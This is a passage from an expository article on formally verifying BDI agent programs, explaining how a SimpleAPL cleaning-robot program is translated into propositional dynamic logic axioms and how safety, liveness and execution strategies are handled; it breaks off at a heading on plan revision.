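# Verifying agent programs: deriving properties from axioms and checking every reachable state

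## What an agent program is and what it means to prove something about it

An agent program is a computer program that chooses an artificial agent's actions from explicitly stored beliefs, goals and plans. Verifying such a program means proving that its behaviour has a stated property, for example that a cleaning robot will end up with every room clean or will never start a job on an empty battery. Unlike testing, which covers the runs somebody thought of trying, a proof covers every run allowed by the mathematical description of the program and its environment. The two main methods are to derive the property from axioms that describe the program, its actions and its environment, and to generate every state the program can reach and check the property on the resulting graph.

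The word "agent" has a fairly definite meaning in this field. Wooldridge and Ciancarini's 2000 survey, *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, reserves it for a system that decides what to do without direct intervention from others, responds in time to changes in its environment, takes the initiative towards its goals, and deals with other agents. An ordinary procedure in Pascal or Java also has a goal of sorts, which is to finish with its postcondition true if its precondition holds when it is called. But this assumes that the environment doesn't change while the procedure runs, and that the reason for running it stays valid. When neither assumption is safe, it helps to store the goals and the information about the world as data, so that the program can choose again when they change. Most agent languages organise these data on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. According to Wooldridge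 and Ciancarini, the first architecture to embody the model explicitly was the Procedural Reasoning System from Stanford Research Institute, and one of its applications, an air-traffic control system, was in field trials at Sydney airport at the time of their survey.

### SimpleAPL and the cleaning agent

Full agent languages have many features that matter little to the principle of verification. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues therefore worked with SimpleAPL, a fragment of the agent language 3APL, in *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007). SimpleAPL keeps beliefs, goals, actions, plans and rules that select plans, but leaves out rules for revising plans, communication between agents, and variables and quantifiers in beliefs and goals. Their later paper, *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, gives a fuller account with a vacuum cleaner as the example.

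The beliefs are a set of propositions, such as `room1` ("the agent is in room 1") and `battery` ("the battery is charged"). The set contains no negations. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent takes any proposition missing from the set to be false, so `-battery` holds exactly when `battery` is absent. Goals may be propositions or negated propositions. An agent never has a goal that it already believes to be true.

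An agent's actions change its beliefs. Each action has one or more preconditions, each with its own postcondition. The agent can perform the action if its beliefs satisfy one of the preconditions. Performing it adds the positive items of the matching postcondition to the agent's beliefs and removes the negated ones. The cleaning agent has four actions.

| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
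| `moveR` | `room1` | `-room1`, `room2` |
| `moveL` | `room2` | `-room2`, `room1` |
| `suck`, in room 1 | `room1`, `battery` | `clean1`, `-battery` |
| `suck`, in room 2 | `room2`, `battery` | `clean2`, `-battery` |
| `charge` | `-battery` | `battery` |

One use of `suck` empties the battery, so the agent can't clean both rooms on a single charge. The entry for `charge` has no condition on the room. The agent goes to room 2 to charge because of its own rules, given below.

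A plan combines actions, and tests of beliefs or goals, by sequence (`;`), conditional choice (`if … then … else`) and repetition (`while`). The agent has no plans at the start and acquires them only through planning rules. Such a rule has a goal condition (which the programmer may omit), then an arrow, a belief condition, a bar, and the plan to adopt when both conditions hold:

```
room-1 rule:      clean1 <-  battery | if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}
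room-2 rule:      clean2 <-  battery | if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
recharging rule:         <- -battery | if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}
```

In the start state the agent believes `room1` and `battery` and has the goals `clean1` and `clean2`.

Alechina and colleagues greatly simplify the model by assuming that the agent's beliefs about its environment are always correct and its actions always succeed, so the belief set also describes the real rooms. Without this assumption, a proof that the agent comes to believe that room 1 is clean would not show that the room is clean. They note that adding the state of the environment to the model would lift the restriction.

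### Configurations and steps

A configuration is a snapshot of the agent during execution. It consists of the belief set σ, the goal set γ and the plan base Π, which holds whatever remains of the plans now under way. The operational semantics of the language is a list of rules for which configuration may follow which in a single step. The rule for actions, for an agent that runs one plan at a time, is typical. If the current plan is α; π (the action α and then the rest, π), and σ satisfies a precondition of α, then

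⟨σ, γ, {α; π}⟩ → ⟨σ′, γ′, {π}⟩

where σ′ is the belief set after the postcondition has taken effect, and γ′ is γ without the goals that σ′ satisfies. The agent drops a goal, in other words, at the very step that achieves it.

From the start, ⟨{room1, battery}, {clean1, clean2}, {}⟩, one possible course goes as follows.

1. The plan base is empty, `clean1` is a goal and `battery` is a belief, so the room-1 rule can fire. Beliefs and goals stay as they are, and the plan base becomes {if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}}.
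2. The belief set contains `room1`, so the conditional reduces to its first branch and the plan base becomes {suck}.
3. The beliefs satisfy the precondition {room1, battery}. The new belief set is ({room1, battery} ∪ {clean1}) \ {battery}, which is {room1, clean1}. Since `clean1` is now a belief, it disappears from the goals, and the agent arrives at ⟨{room1, clean1}, {clean2}, {}⟩.

The first step could have been different, because the conditions of the room-2 rule also hold at the start. The semantics allows either rule to fire, so a proof about the program has to hold for both choices. The program's state graph consists of all the configurations the agent can reach from the start and the steps between them. Much of the literature calls this graph a transition system.

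Which steps are possible also depends on the execution strategy. Under the non-interleaved strategy, the agent finishes one plan before it adopts another. Under the interleaved strategy, it may at any moment adopt another plan or carry out the next step of any plan it has. Alechina and colleagues give semantics for both and hold that neither is best for every task, because an agent that finishes each plan first cannot turn to an urgent new goal, while one that interleaves its plans risks interference between them.

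The cleaning agent's plans can interfere with each other. Suppose it adopts the plans for both rooms at the start and evaluates both conditionals while it is still in room 1. The first plan then has `suck` left to run, and the second has `moveR; suck`. If `moveR` runs next, the `suck` meant for room 1 cleans room 2 and empties the battery. The second plan has to wait for a recharge and then cleans room 2 again. Room 1 is still dirty, so the agent has to fire the room-1 rule a second time. A theorem about this program therefore describes its behaviour under a given strategy, and *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010) builds a family of logics for SimpleAPL to accommodate different strategies. Below, the cleaning agent runs one plan at a time unless stated otherwise.

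### Statements about beliefs, goals and runs

To prove a property, one first needs a language to state it in. The logic of Alechina and colleagues has two operators for the agent's state. The formula Bp is true in a state if p is in the belief set, and Gp is true if p is in the goal set. These operators make it easier to write general laws such as Bp → ¬Gp, which means that no agent has as a goal what it already believes. Such laws are hard to write if "the agent believes p" and "the agent has the goal p" are encoded as bare propositions u₁ and u₂, because nothing in u₁ and u₂ shows that they concern the same p.

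Two further operators come from propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a modal logic for reasoning about programs. For a program ρ, the formula [ρ]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every terminating run of ρ from there, and ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one. Programs can be single actions, or compounds formed by sequence, choice, repetition and tests. Plans do not appear among the states of this logic, which are pairs of beliefs and goals; they appear inside the brackets, as programs. (An explicit operator for having a plan came later, in the work that Alechina (2012), in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, presented.)

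Let vac stand for one full cycle of the cleaning agent, in which it fires one applicable rule and completes the plan. In the start state, ⟨vac⟩Bclean1 is true because the agent may begin with room 1, but [vac]Bclean1 is false because it may begin with room 2. [vac]¬Bbattery is true because the cycle ends with a flat battery either way. [charge]φ is also true in the start state, for any φ. The battery is full, so `charge` has no run from there, and a claim about all runs is trivially true when there are none.

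Both PDL operators concern the state in which a program ends. Temporal logic concerns whole runs, with operators such as "always φ", which is true of a run if φ holds in every state along it, and "eventually φ", which is true if φ holds in at least one. Suppose the agent cleans room 1, moves right and recharges. The formula [suck; moveR; charge]Bbattery is true at the start, but "always Bbattery" is false of that run because the battery is flat in the middle. PDL can also describe intermediate states if the program inside the brackets is repeated. The star in [vac*]φ means "any number of times, including none", so the formula is true when φ holds at the start and after every completed cycle.

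### Safety and liveness

Verifiers sort properties of runs into two kinds, safety and liveness, because the two need different proofs. Informally, a safety property is that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives precise definitions. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite initial part that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing has then happened at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen. Many properties are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every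 property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, total correctness combines partial correctness (if the program ends, it ends in the right state), which is a safety property, with termination, which is a liveness property.

A safety proof usually uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "The agent believes exactly one of `room1` and `room2`" is an invariant of the cleaning agent because it is true at the start, `moveR` and `moveL` replace one belief with the other, and `suck` and `charge` change neither.

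Proving liveness requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which relies on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. For the cleaning agent, this quantity can be twice the number of goals it still has, plus one if the battery is flat. The total starts at 4. A cleaning cycle subtracts two by removing a goal and adds one by emptying the battery, so the total falls by one. A recharging cycle also lowers it by one. After three cycles the total is 1, so no goals can remain. Since the agent drops a cleaning goal only when it believes the room is clean, both rooms are clean by then, whichever it cleaned first.

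Alechina and colleagues use "safety" and "liveness" differently from Alpern and Schneider. Their safety properties have the form "if the start condition holds, then [program]ψ", and their liveness properties have the form "if the start condition holds, then ⟨program⟩ψ". This form of liveness is much weaker than Alpern and Schneider's, since one successful run is enough to make it true. Their safety properties are also limited, because the box operator does not cover runs that never finish.

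A small change to the cleaning agent can leave it stuck even though two formulas about its success remain true. If we replace the condition `battery` in the room-2 rule with one that always holds, and the agent cleans room 1 first, its battery is then flat and `clean2` is still a goal, so it may fire either the recharging rule or the altered room-2 rule. If it fires the room-2 rule, it moves to room 2 but cannot perform `suck`. Under the non-interleaved strategy, it cannot use the recharging rule until it finishes the current plan, so it stays there forever and room 2 stays dirty. Yet [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2), where vac³ means three cycles in a row, is still true in the start state of the altered program, and so is ⟨vac³⟩(Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2). The first formula covers only runs that complete all three cycles, which excludes the stuck run because it never completes its second cycle. The second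 formula requires only that some run succeed, and other runs do. However, "Eventually both rooms are clean" is false when taken over all runs. Alpern and Schneider give freedom from deadlock as an example of a safety property, and it needs a separate proof for an agent whose plans can block.

### Reading beliefs and goals off the stored state

Defining B as membership in a stored set gives it far fewer properties than belief has in KD45, the standard logic of belief. In KD45, an agent's beliefs are consistent, the agent believes everything that follows from them (closure under consequence), and it has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe. Alechina and colleagues argue that the right properties for B depend on what the program computes. Closure is a fair description of an agent that contains a complete classical reasoner, but it is false of one that only looks up literals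 in a database, and proofs that rely on closure can then be wrong about the program.

Suppose the designer of the cleaning agent adds a goal `allclean`, meant to be true when both rooms are clean, but forgets to put `allclean` in any postcondition. After the agent cleans the second room, its belief set contains `clean1` and `clean2`. A perfect reasoner who knew what `allclean` meant would now believe it, but this agent doesn't, because the literal is not in its belief set, so it keeps the goal forever. In a logic where beliefs are closed under logical consequence, with an axiom for the meaning of `allclean`, one could give a valid proof that the agent drops the goal, even though the program still has the bug.

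Wooldridge (1992), in *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, observed that most logics of belief and desire offer little on agent architecture and tend to assume perfect reasoners. Wooldridge and Ciancarini call the semantics of such logics ungrounded, because these logics interpret belief and desire through relations between possible worlds, and nobody has a general way to find those relations in a running program.

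*What Can Machines Know* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) examines an external notion of knowledge that does not require stored beliefs. An observer ascribes this knowledge to a machine on the basis of information, and it can satisfy all the axioms of the strong modal logic S5. This notion is useful for analysing what information a system carries. It is less useful for predicting which rule a SimpleAPL agent will fire, because that depends on a lookup in the agent's stored beliefs.

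### Derivability and truth in a model

Given a program, a semantics and a language for properties, we can ask two questions about a property φ. The first is whether φ follows from a set of axioms Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ. We show that it does by giving a derivation, a finite list of formulas in which each is an axiom or comes from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The second is whether φ is true in a particular model M, written M ⊨ φ, where M might be the state graph of the cleaning agent from its start state. We answer this by inspecting M.

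Wooldridge and Ciancarini divide the verification of agent systems into axiomatic and semantic approaches. The axiomatic approach, which goes back to Hoare's work in the late 1960s, involves systematically deriving a logical theory of the program's behaviour from its text, then proving that the specification is a theorem of that theory. The semantic approach, model checking, involves generating from the program a model that encodes all its possible computations, then determining whether the specification is true in that model. They saw the difficulty of proof as the weakness of the axiomatic approach, since proof is already hard in classical logic and becomes harder with temporal and modal operators. Their concern about model checking was how to obtain the model from an actual program. Efficient algorithms for checking BDI formulas against a given model already existed, but it was unclear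 how to generate that model because the logics were ungrounded.

That worry mostly goes away for SimpleAPL, because B and G are facts about σ and γ, so the operational semantics itself yields the model. The same definitions supply the axioms, which Alechina and colleagues proved sound and complete, meaning that a statement can be derived from them exactly when it is true in every model that fits the action specifications. *Logic-based specification languages for intelligent software agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2004) describes deductive verification as possible where the implementation language has an axiomatisation, and model checking as the course to follow otherwise. In the SimpleAPL work, theorem proving was closer to being the fallback. Both methods were possible in principle, and the group chose theorem proving because it knew of theorem provers for PDL but no model checker.

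The choice also arises outside agent programs. Pnueli, in *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, connects it with the duality of proof and model in classical logic. Researchers in knowledge representation have had the same argument about what it means for an agent to know a fact. On the standard view, as Fagin (1994) summarises it in *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases*, the agent knows what is provable from its stored formulas. Halpern and Vardi argued for working with a semantic model instead.

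Soundness and completeness connect the two questions, but the questions still differ because Γ usually has many models and M is only one of them. In the two-room example, the invariant above shows that no run from the start state reaches a belief set containing both `room1` and `room2`. Such a state is therefore not in the state graph, and someone checking the graph can ignore it. In that state, two preconditions of `suck` would hold at once, although SimpleAPL requires the preconditions of an action to be mutually exclusive. The preconditions and postconditions alone do not exclude the state, so someone reasoning from axioms has to rule it out explicitly. Alechina and colleagues do so with the domain axioms ¬(Broom1 ∧ Broom2) and Broom1 ∨ Broom2. Reasoning from axioms gives more general results, because a formula derived from them holds in every state of every model that satisfies them,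 including states that no run from this start state would visit.

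## Turning the program and its actions into axioms

Before a verifier can derive anything about an agent program, the program and its actions must be written in the logic. Alechina and colleagues translate SimpleAPL into propositional dynamic logic clause by clause, which gives an expression for the whole program. They obtain the axioms from the actions' preconditions and postconditions.

### Beliefs, goals and plans as PDL expressions

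The translation uses three functions: f_b for conditions on beliefs, f_g for conditions on goals, and f_p for plans.

| SimpleAPL | PDL |
|---|---|
| belief condition `p` | Bp |
| belief condition `-p` | ¬Bp |
| goal condition `p` | Gp |
| goal condition `-p` | G−p |
| action α | α |
| π₁; π₂ | f_p(π₁); f_p(π₂) |
| if φ then π₁ else π₂ | (f_b(φ)?; f_p(π₁)) ∪ ((¬f_b(φ))?; f_p(π₂)) |
| while φ do π | (f_b(φ)?; f_p(π))*; (¬f_b(φ))? |

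The translation treats the minus sign differently in belief and goal conditions. Under the closed-world assumption, the belief condition `-battery` becomes ¬Bbattery. The goal condition `-p` becomes G−p, because the goal set can contain `-p` itself. This differs from ¬Gp, which means that the agent does not have p as a goal. Belief conditions can also contain "and" and "or", which become ∧ and ∨. Goal conditions allow only "or", because "p and q" would require a single goal that entails both, and every SimpleAPL goal is a single literal.

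The translation of "if" and "while" uses the PDL test φ?, which ends immediately in the same state if φ is true and has no run if φ is false. The union ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ is a free choice between two programs. But the translation of "if" puts a test before each branch, and one test is the negation of the other, so exactly one branch is open in any state.

A "while" loop such as `while -battery do {charge}` becomes ((¬Bbattery)?; charge)*; Bbattery?, where the star permits any number of rounds. If the battery starts flat, a run with no rounds fails the closing test, and a run with two or more fails the opening test of its second round because the battery is already full. Only the run with one round remains, as intended. A loop that never ends has no run in the translation. For example, if the agent starts in room 1 with the plan `while -clean1 do {moveR; moveL}`, the closing test fails after any number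 of rounds, so every formula [ρ]φ about this loop is trivially true.

To fire a rule is to test its goal and belief conditions and then carry out its plan. One cycle of the cleaning agent is therefore a choice between three programs, one for each rule:

```
vac =  ( (Gclean1 ∧ Bbattery)? ; ( (Broom1? ; suck)   ∪ ((¬Broom1)? ; moveL ; suck) ) )
     ∪ ( (Gclean2 ∧ Bbattery)? ; ( (Broom2? ; suck)   ∪ ((¬Broom2)? ; moveR ; suck) ) )
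     ∪ ( (¬Bbattery)?          ; ( (Broom2? ; charge) ∪ ((¬Broom2)? ; moveR ; charge) ) )
```

The formula printed in the paper lacks the brackets around the inner choices. Since `;` conventionally binds more tightly than ∪, the second half of each conditional then loses its guard, and an agent in room 2 may move left and use `suck` whether or not it has the goal `clean1`. As a result, the theorem [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2), which is true with the brackets, becomes false. Suppose the agent cleans room 1 in its first cycle and recharges in room 2 in its second. With the brackets, it must clean room 2 in the third, because `clean1` is no longer a goal, but without them it may go back and clean room 1 again.

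### The five axioms

The axiom system starts from classical propositional logic and the standard axioms of PDL, which break compound programs into their parts:

```
[ρ₁ ; ρ₂]φ  ↔  [ρ₁][ρ₂]φ
[ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂]φ  ↔  [ρ₁]φ ∧ [ρ₂]φ
[ψ?]φ       ↔  (ψ → φ)
[ρ*]φ       ↔  φ ∧ [ρ][ρ*]φ
```

There is also an induction axiom for the star: if φ holds now, and after any number of rounds of ρ one more round preserves φ, then φ holds after every number of rounds. These axioms reduce a question about vac to questions about `suck`, `moveL`, `moveR` and `charge`. But they are true of every program and don't describe batteries or rooms, so Alechina and colleagues add five axiom schemes for the agent. In the last three, α is any action, and prec₁ to precₖ are its preconditions, each with a matching postcondition.

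```
A1   Bp → ¬Gp
A2   G−p → Bp
A3   f_b(prec_j) ∧ Φ → [α](f_b(post_j) ∧ Φ)      (Φ contains no proposition from post_j)
A4   ¬f_b(prec_1) ∧ … ∧ ¬f_b(prec_k) → ¬⟨α⟩⊤
A5   f_b(prec_j) → ⟨α⟩⊤
```

The symbol ⊤ stands for a formula that is always true, so ⟨α⟩⊤ means simply that α has a run from the present state.

A1 is the law, mentioned earlier, that the agent cannot have as a goal anything it already believes, and A2 is the corresponding law for negated goals. The goal `-p` is to reach a state in which p is absent from the beliefs, so the agent can have it only while it believes p.

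A3 gives the effect of an action together with everything the action leaves alone. For `suck` in room 1, with Φ chosen as Broom1 ∧ Gclean2, one instance is

Broom1 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean2 → [suck](Bclean1 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Broom1 ∧ Gclean2)

The postcondition supplies Bclean1 and ¬Bbattery. Φ supplies the rest, which makes A3 a frame axiom, one that states what an action does not change. Without Φ, a verifier could derive from A3 that room 1 is clean and the battery is flat after `suck`, but not where the agent is or whether it still has the goal `clean2`. It then could not start a proof about the next cycle, which depends on the agent's location and goals.

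The goal `clean1` does not appear in this instance because it contains a proposition from the postcondition and so cannot be part of Φ. This exclusion is correct, since the agent drops the goal at that step. We need no separate axiom for dropping goals here, because A3 gives Bclean1 after the action, and A1 then gives ¬Gclean1.

The printed condition on Φ is slightly too weak, because it excludes only the propositions in the postcondition. Φ must also contain no program operators. Otherwise we could choose ⟨suck⟩⊤ as Φ, since it contains no propositions, and derive that an agent able to use `suck` now can still use it afterwards, when its battery is flat. In every instance of A3 that Alechina and colleagues use, Φ is a plain combination of beliefs and goals.

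A4 rules out actions whose preconditions fail. For `moveR`, which has the single precondition `room1`, it reads

¬Broom1 → ¬⟨moveR⟩⊤

The left-hand side must negate every precondition of the action. An agent outside room 1 may still be able to use `suck`, because it may be in room 2 with a charged battery.

A5 is the converse. An action does have a run when one of its preconditions holds, for example

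Broom1 ∧ Bbattery → ⟨suck⟩⊤

A3 has a box on its right-hand side, and a box formula is true when the action has no runs, so an agent whose actions never worked would satisfy every instance of A3. We therefore need A5 to conclude ⟨suck⟩Bclean1, that there is a run of `suck` after which the agent believes that room 1 is clean. Without A4, the axioms would allow `suck` to run on a flat battery with any result, and we could prove little about all runs of a plan that contains `suck`.

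### Soundness and completeness

A model of this logic consists of a set of states, each with its beliefs and goals, and a relation for each action. The relation links two states exactly when the action specification allows the step. Alechina and colleagues state that the axiom system is sound (every derivable formula is valid, meaning true in every state of every model) and weakly complete (every valid formula is derivable) for these models.

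Soundness is easier to prove than completeness. It follows by induction on the length of a derivation, because each axiom is valid and the rules of inference preserve validity.

For completeness, call a formula consistent if the axioms do not refute it. It is enough to show that every consistent formula is true somewhere. If φ is not derivable, then ¬φ is consistent, so some state of some model makes ¬φ true, and φ is not valid. To find such a state for a consistent formula χ, the proof builds a finite model out of formulas:

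1. Collect the subformulas of χ and the formulas that result from unpacking its programs, along with the preconditions and postconditions of the actions in χ and the negations of all these. This set is finite.
2. Take as states the maximal consistent subsets of this collection, which are in effect the complete descriptions of a situation that the axioms permit.
3. Link state A to state B by the action α if the formulas in A are jointly consistent with ⟨α⟩(all the formulas in B).
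4. Let the agent believe p in state A exactly when Bp is one of the formulas in A, and treat goals in the same way.

By the standard argument for PDL, a formula from the collection is then true in a state exactly when it belongs to that state. Since χ is consistent, it belongs to at least one state.

The last step is to check that the actions behave as specified. A4 rules out an α-step from any state where all the preconditions of α fail. A5 guarantees an α-step from any state where at least one precondition holds, and A3 ensures that every such step leads to a state where the corresponding postcondition holds and unrelated facts are unchanged. A1 and A2 keep beliefs and goals separate.

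The proof does not check goals about the propositions that an action changes, and the printed axioms appear slightly too weak to cover them. An agent with a charged battery does not have the goal `battery`, and in the models an action can remove goals but never add them, so the formula Broom1 ∧ Bbattery → [suck]¬Gbattery is valid. But it does not follow from A3, because Φ may not contain `battery`, or from A1, which no longer applies once the belief is gone. One could repair the system by adding ¬Gp → [α]¬Gp and Gp → [α](Gp ∨ Bp), with the matching schemes for negated goals. The cleaning agent does not need the repair, since its only goals are `clean1` and `clean2` and no action makes a clean room dirty.

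The theorem is only weakly complete because it concerns single formulas. Strong completeness would mean that whenever a set of formulas Γ, possibly infinite, implies φ, there is a derivation of φ from Γ. Alechina and colleagues rule this out on the ground that PDL is not compact. In a compact logic, a set of formulas has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. Now take the infinite set

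⟨α*⟩φ, ¬φ, ¬⟨α⟩φ, ¬⟨α; α⟩φ, ¬⟨α; α; α⟩φ, …

The first formula means that some number of α-steps leads to φ, and the others together exclude every number. The whole set has no model, so it implies a contradiction. Any finite part of it has a model, in which reaching φ takes more steps than any of the excluded numbers. A derivation can use only finitely many premises, so no derivation reaches the contradiction.

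This example needs chains of states of unlimited length, which an agent with a fixed, finite set of propositions does not have, so it is a fact about PDL in general. It does not hinder verification, because a claim about the cleaning agent is a single formula, an implication from a description of the start state to a program formula.

### How the execution strategy enters the formula

Axioms A1 to A5 cover what the agent is able to do, but not its planning rules or the order in which it works on its plans. In the first version of the logic, the program expression includes both.

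Let Λ be the set of planning rules, where rule rᵢ has the goal condition κᵢ, the belief condition βᵢ and the plan πᵢ. For an agent that finishes one plan before it chooses another, the expression is

ξ(Λ) = ( ⋃ over all rᵢ in Λ of ( (f_g(κᵢ) ∧ f_b(βᵢ))?; f_p(πᵢ) ) )⁺

where ρ⁺ means one or more repetitions of ρ. For the cleaning agent, this is vac⁺. The strategy lies in the shape of the expression: a whole plan follows the test for its rule, and the loop cannot start again until that plan has ended.

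Since vac⁺ covers one or more cycles, [vac⁺]ψ means that ψ holds after every cycle. This suits invariants but not goals that take several cycles to reach. For example, [vac⁺](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) is false in the start state because only one room is clean after the first cycle, so the theorem about the two clean rooms uses vac³.

An agent that interleaves its plans needs another operator. The program ρ₁ ‖ ρ₂ runs the steps of ρ₁ and ρ₂ in any mixed order that respects the order within each. If ρ₁ is a₁; a₂ and ρ₂ is the single step b, then b can come first, last or in the middle. With this operator the expression becomes

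ξⁱ(Λ) = ⋃ over all non-empty Λ′ ⊆ Λ of ‖ over all rᵢ in Λ′ of ( (f_g(κᵢ) ∧ f_b(βᵢ))?; f_p(πᵢ) )⁺

The agent does not have to use all of its rules, so the expression is a choice between subsets of them. The cleaning agent has seven such subsets. Within a subset, each rule fires at least once and may fire again only after the plan from its previous firing has finished. The operational semantics likewise prevents a rule from firing while a plan it generated is still in the plan base.

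Interleaving also requires a change in what counts as a run. Suppose the agent is in room 1 with a charged battery, and consider the program (suck; suck) ‖ charge. It can run as `suck`, `charge`, `suck`. But suck; suck cannot run alone from that state, because the first `suck` empties the battery, so a definition of ‖ that interleaved only complete runs of the two parts would miss this run. Alechina and colleagues therefore let a program have paths with gaps, in which one step ends in one state and the next step begins in another. Another program may fill the gap, as `charge` does here, and only paths without gaps count when evaluating [ρ]φ or ⟨ρ⟩φ. This corrects their earlier definition in *Reasoning about agent execution strategies* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2008), which joined paths only where one ended in the state in which the next began, and so excluded the run above.

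The operator ‖ does not let PDL express anything new, since every formula that contains it has an equivalent without it. But the equivalent of a formula of size n may be doubly exponential in size, of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a bound that Alechina and colleagues take from Abrahamson's 1980 doctoral thesis. A theorem prover for ordinary PDL does not accept ‖, so to verify an interleaving agent one must either use the potentially much longer equivalent or adapt the prover.

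### From the logic back to the program

A derivation from A1 to A5 is a proof about an expression such as vac. It is also a proof about the program only if the expression and the program have the same runs. Whether they do is not obvious, because the models of the logic contain far more steps than the agent will ever take. In a model, an agent in room 1 can always perform `moveR`, even if none of its plans calls for it. Only the expression inside the brackets excludes steps that the program doesn't take.

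A state of the model matches a configuration if both have the same beliefs and goals. Alechina and colleagues prove that, if the start state matches the initial configuration and the agent runs one plan at a time, a configuration with an empty plan base is reachable under the operational semantics if and only if a matching state is reachable in the model along a path described by ξ(Λ).

The proof first shows, by induction on the structure of a plan π, that executing π can take the agent from one set of beliefs and goals to another exactly when f_p(π) links the corresponding states. A second induction, on the number of cycles, extends this result to the whole program.

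With interleaving, the same statement holds for ξⁱ(Λ), but the states of the model contain no plans, so the proof also has to record, next to each state on a path, what is left of each plan in progress. If two plans both have `suck` as their next step, a `suck` on the path could belong to either. Later steps on the path may show which plan continues, and if both assignments fit, the choice between them is arbitrary.

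Without the theorem, one could have a flawless proof about the wrong program. Take the formula [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2), which is true in the start state, and suppose that the interpreter actually interleaves plans. The two cleaning plans can then interfere as described earlier, in a run with these steps:

```
(Gclean1 ∧ Bbattery)?    the room-1 rule fires
Broom1?                  its plan is now: suck
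(Gclean2 ∧ Bbattery)?    the room-2 rule fires
(¬Broom2)?               its plan is now: moveR; suck
moveR
suck                     last step of the room-1 plan, but it cleans room 2
(¬Bbattery)?             the recharging rule fires
Broom2?                  its plan is now: charge
charge
suck                     last step of the room-2 plan: it cleans room 2 again
```

Three rules have fired and three plans have run to completion, but room 1 is still dirty. The proof of the formula is correct, but it concerns vac³, and this is a run of ξⁱ(Λ) instead. The correspondence theorem for the interleaved strategy shows that ξⁱ(Λ) is the expression to use.

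A slip in a definition can have the same effect. The theorem-proving paper gives the rule for updating beliefs as σ ∪ ({p : p ∈ post} \ {p : −p ∈ post}). Read literally, this removes nothing from σ, so the agent would never stop believing `battery`, while A3 yields ¬Bbattery after `suck`. The text next to the formula makes the intention clear, and Alechina's 2012 talk places the brackets correctly: (σ ∪ {p : p ∈ post}) \ {p : −p ∈ post}.

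The theorem covers only configurations with an empty plan base, which occur between plans. If a condition fails halfway through a plan but holds again at the end, the failure does not show up in [vac⁺]ψ. Neither does a blocked plan, such as that of the altered agent stuck in room 2.

### Execution strategies as axioms

Verifying the same program under another strategy requires a new program expression and a new proof of correspondence. In 2008, Alechina and colleagues instead kept one expression for the program, broad enough to allow any interleaving, and put the strategy into the axioms. They developed the idea in their 2010 paper on deliberation and applied it to four strategies.

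The later logic has two new kinds of atomic step, δrᵢ for firing rule i and eᵢ for the end of its plan. It also has a flag startᵢ, which δrᵢ sets to true and eᵢ sets back to false. The building block of the program expression is now δrᵢ; f_p(πᵢ); eᵢ, and the expression interleaves repetitions of these blocks for any non-empty subset of the rules. The test of the rule's conditions has moved out of the expression and into the axioms for δrᵢ. For the fully interleaved strategy these are

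```
¬start_i ∧ f_g(κ_i) ∧ f_b(β_i) ∧ φ  →  ⟨[δr_i]⟩(start_i ∧ φ)      (φ does not contain start_i)
start_i ∨ ¬(f_g(κ_i) ∧ f_b(β_i))    →  [δr_i]⊥
```

Here ⟨[ρ]⟩φ is short for [ρ]φ ∧ ⟨ρ⟩φ, and ⊥ is always false, so [δrᵢ]⊥ means that the rule cannot fire. The first axiom means that a rule can fire if its conditions hold and its own plan is not already under way, and that firing it changes only the flag. The second means that the rule cannot fire otherwise.

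To get the non-interleaved strategy, one only has to replace ¬startᵢ in the first axiom with the conjunction of ¬startⱼ for all rules j, and startᵢ in the second with the disjunction of all the startⱼ. No rule can then fire while any plan is under way. In the cleaning agent, once the room-1 rule fires, the room-2 rule has to wait until e₁ marks the end of the room-1 plan. The 2008 paper points out that under these axioms the general expression reduces to a loop that runs one block at a time, so the two ways of writing the strategy agree.

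The other two strategies in the 2010 paper alternate between choosing plans and executing them. The agent fires one rule, then executes one step of a single plan or one step of every plan, depending on the strategy. The axioms for these strategies need another flag, stepᵢ, to record that plan i has just had its turn. In the example, an agent is at home while it is raining and wants to have breakfast and to be at work. One rule makes it take an umbrella and walk to work, and the other makes it eat breakfast. Both rules require it to be at home.

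If the agent runs one plan at a time, it may choose work first, and then it can no longer eat at home. It can also miss breakfast under full interleaving and under the strategy that takes one step of one plan. If it takes one step of every plan in each round, it always achieves both goals. If it begins with the rule for work, its first step only checks whether it is raining. It then adopts the breakfast plan and eats in the same round in which it picks up the umbrella, before it walks anywhere.

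Alechina and colleagues express this guarantee by putting the whole program expression inside ⟨[…]⟩. Taken literally, this is too strong because the expression also covers a run that stops after breakfast. [vac⁺](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) is false for the same reason. The claim holds for runs that continue until the agent has no plans left and no rule that can fire.

In the 2010 version, an agent abandons a plan when its next action is impossible, instead of blocking as before. The logic models this with a flag failᵢ. Once failᵢ is true, the remaining steps of plan i run without effect until eᵢ clears the flags. The altered cleaning agent that got stuck in room 2 with a flat battery would therefore drop its plan and could then recharge.

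Alechina and colleagues see modularity as the advantage of expressing strategies as axioms, since a verifier can compare strategies by changing a few axioms without changing the translated program. They expect the method to work for any strategy with distinct phases, such as choosing plans and executing them. However, the flags enlarge the set of states, and every program expression now contains the interleaving operator, even for agents that never interleave. For a single non-interleaving agent, vac⁺ is the simpler formula.

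### Plan revision

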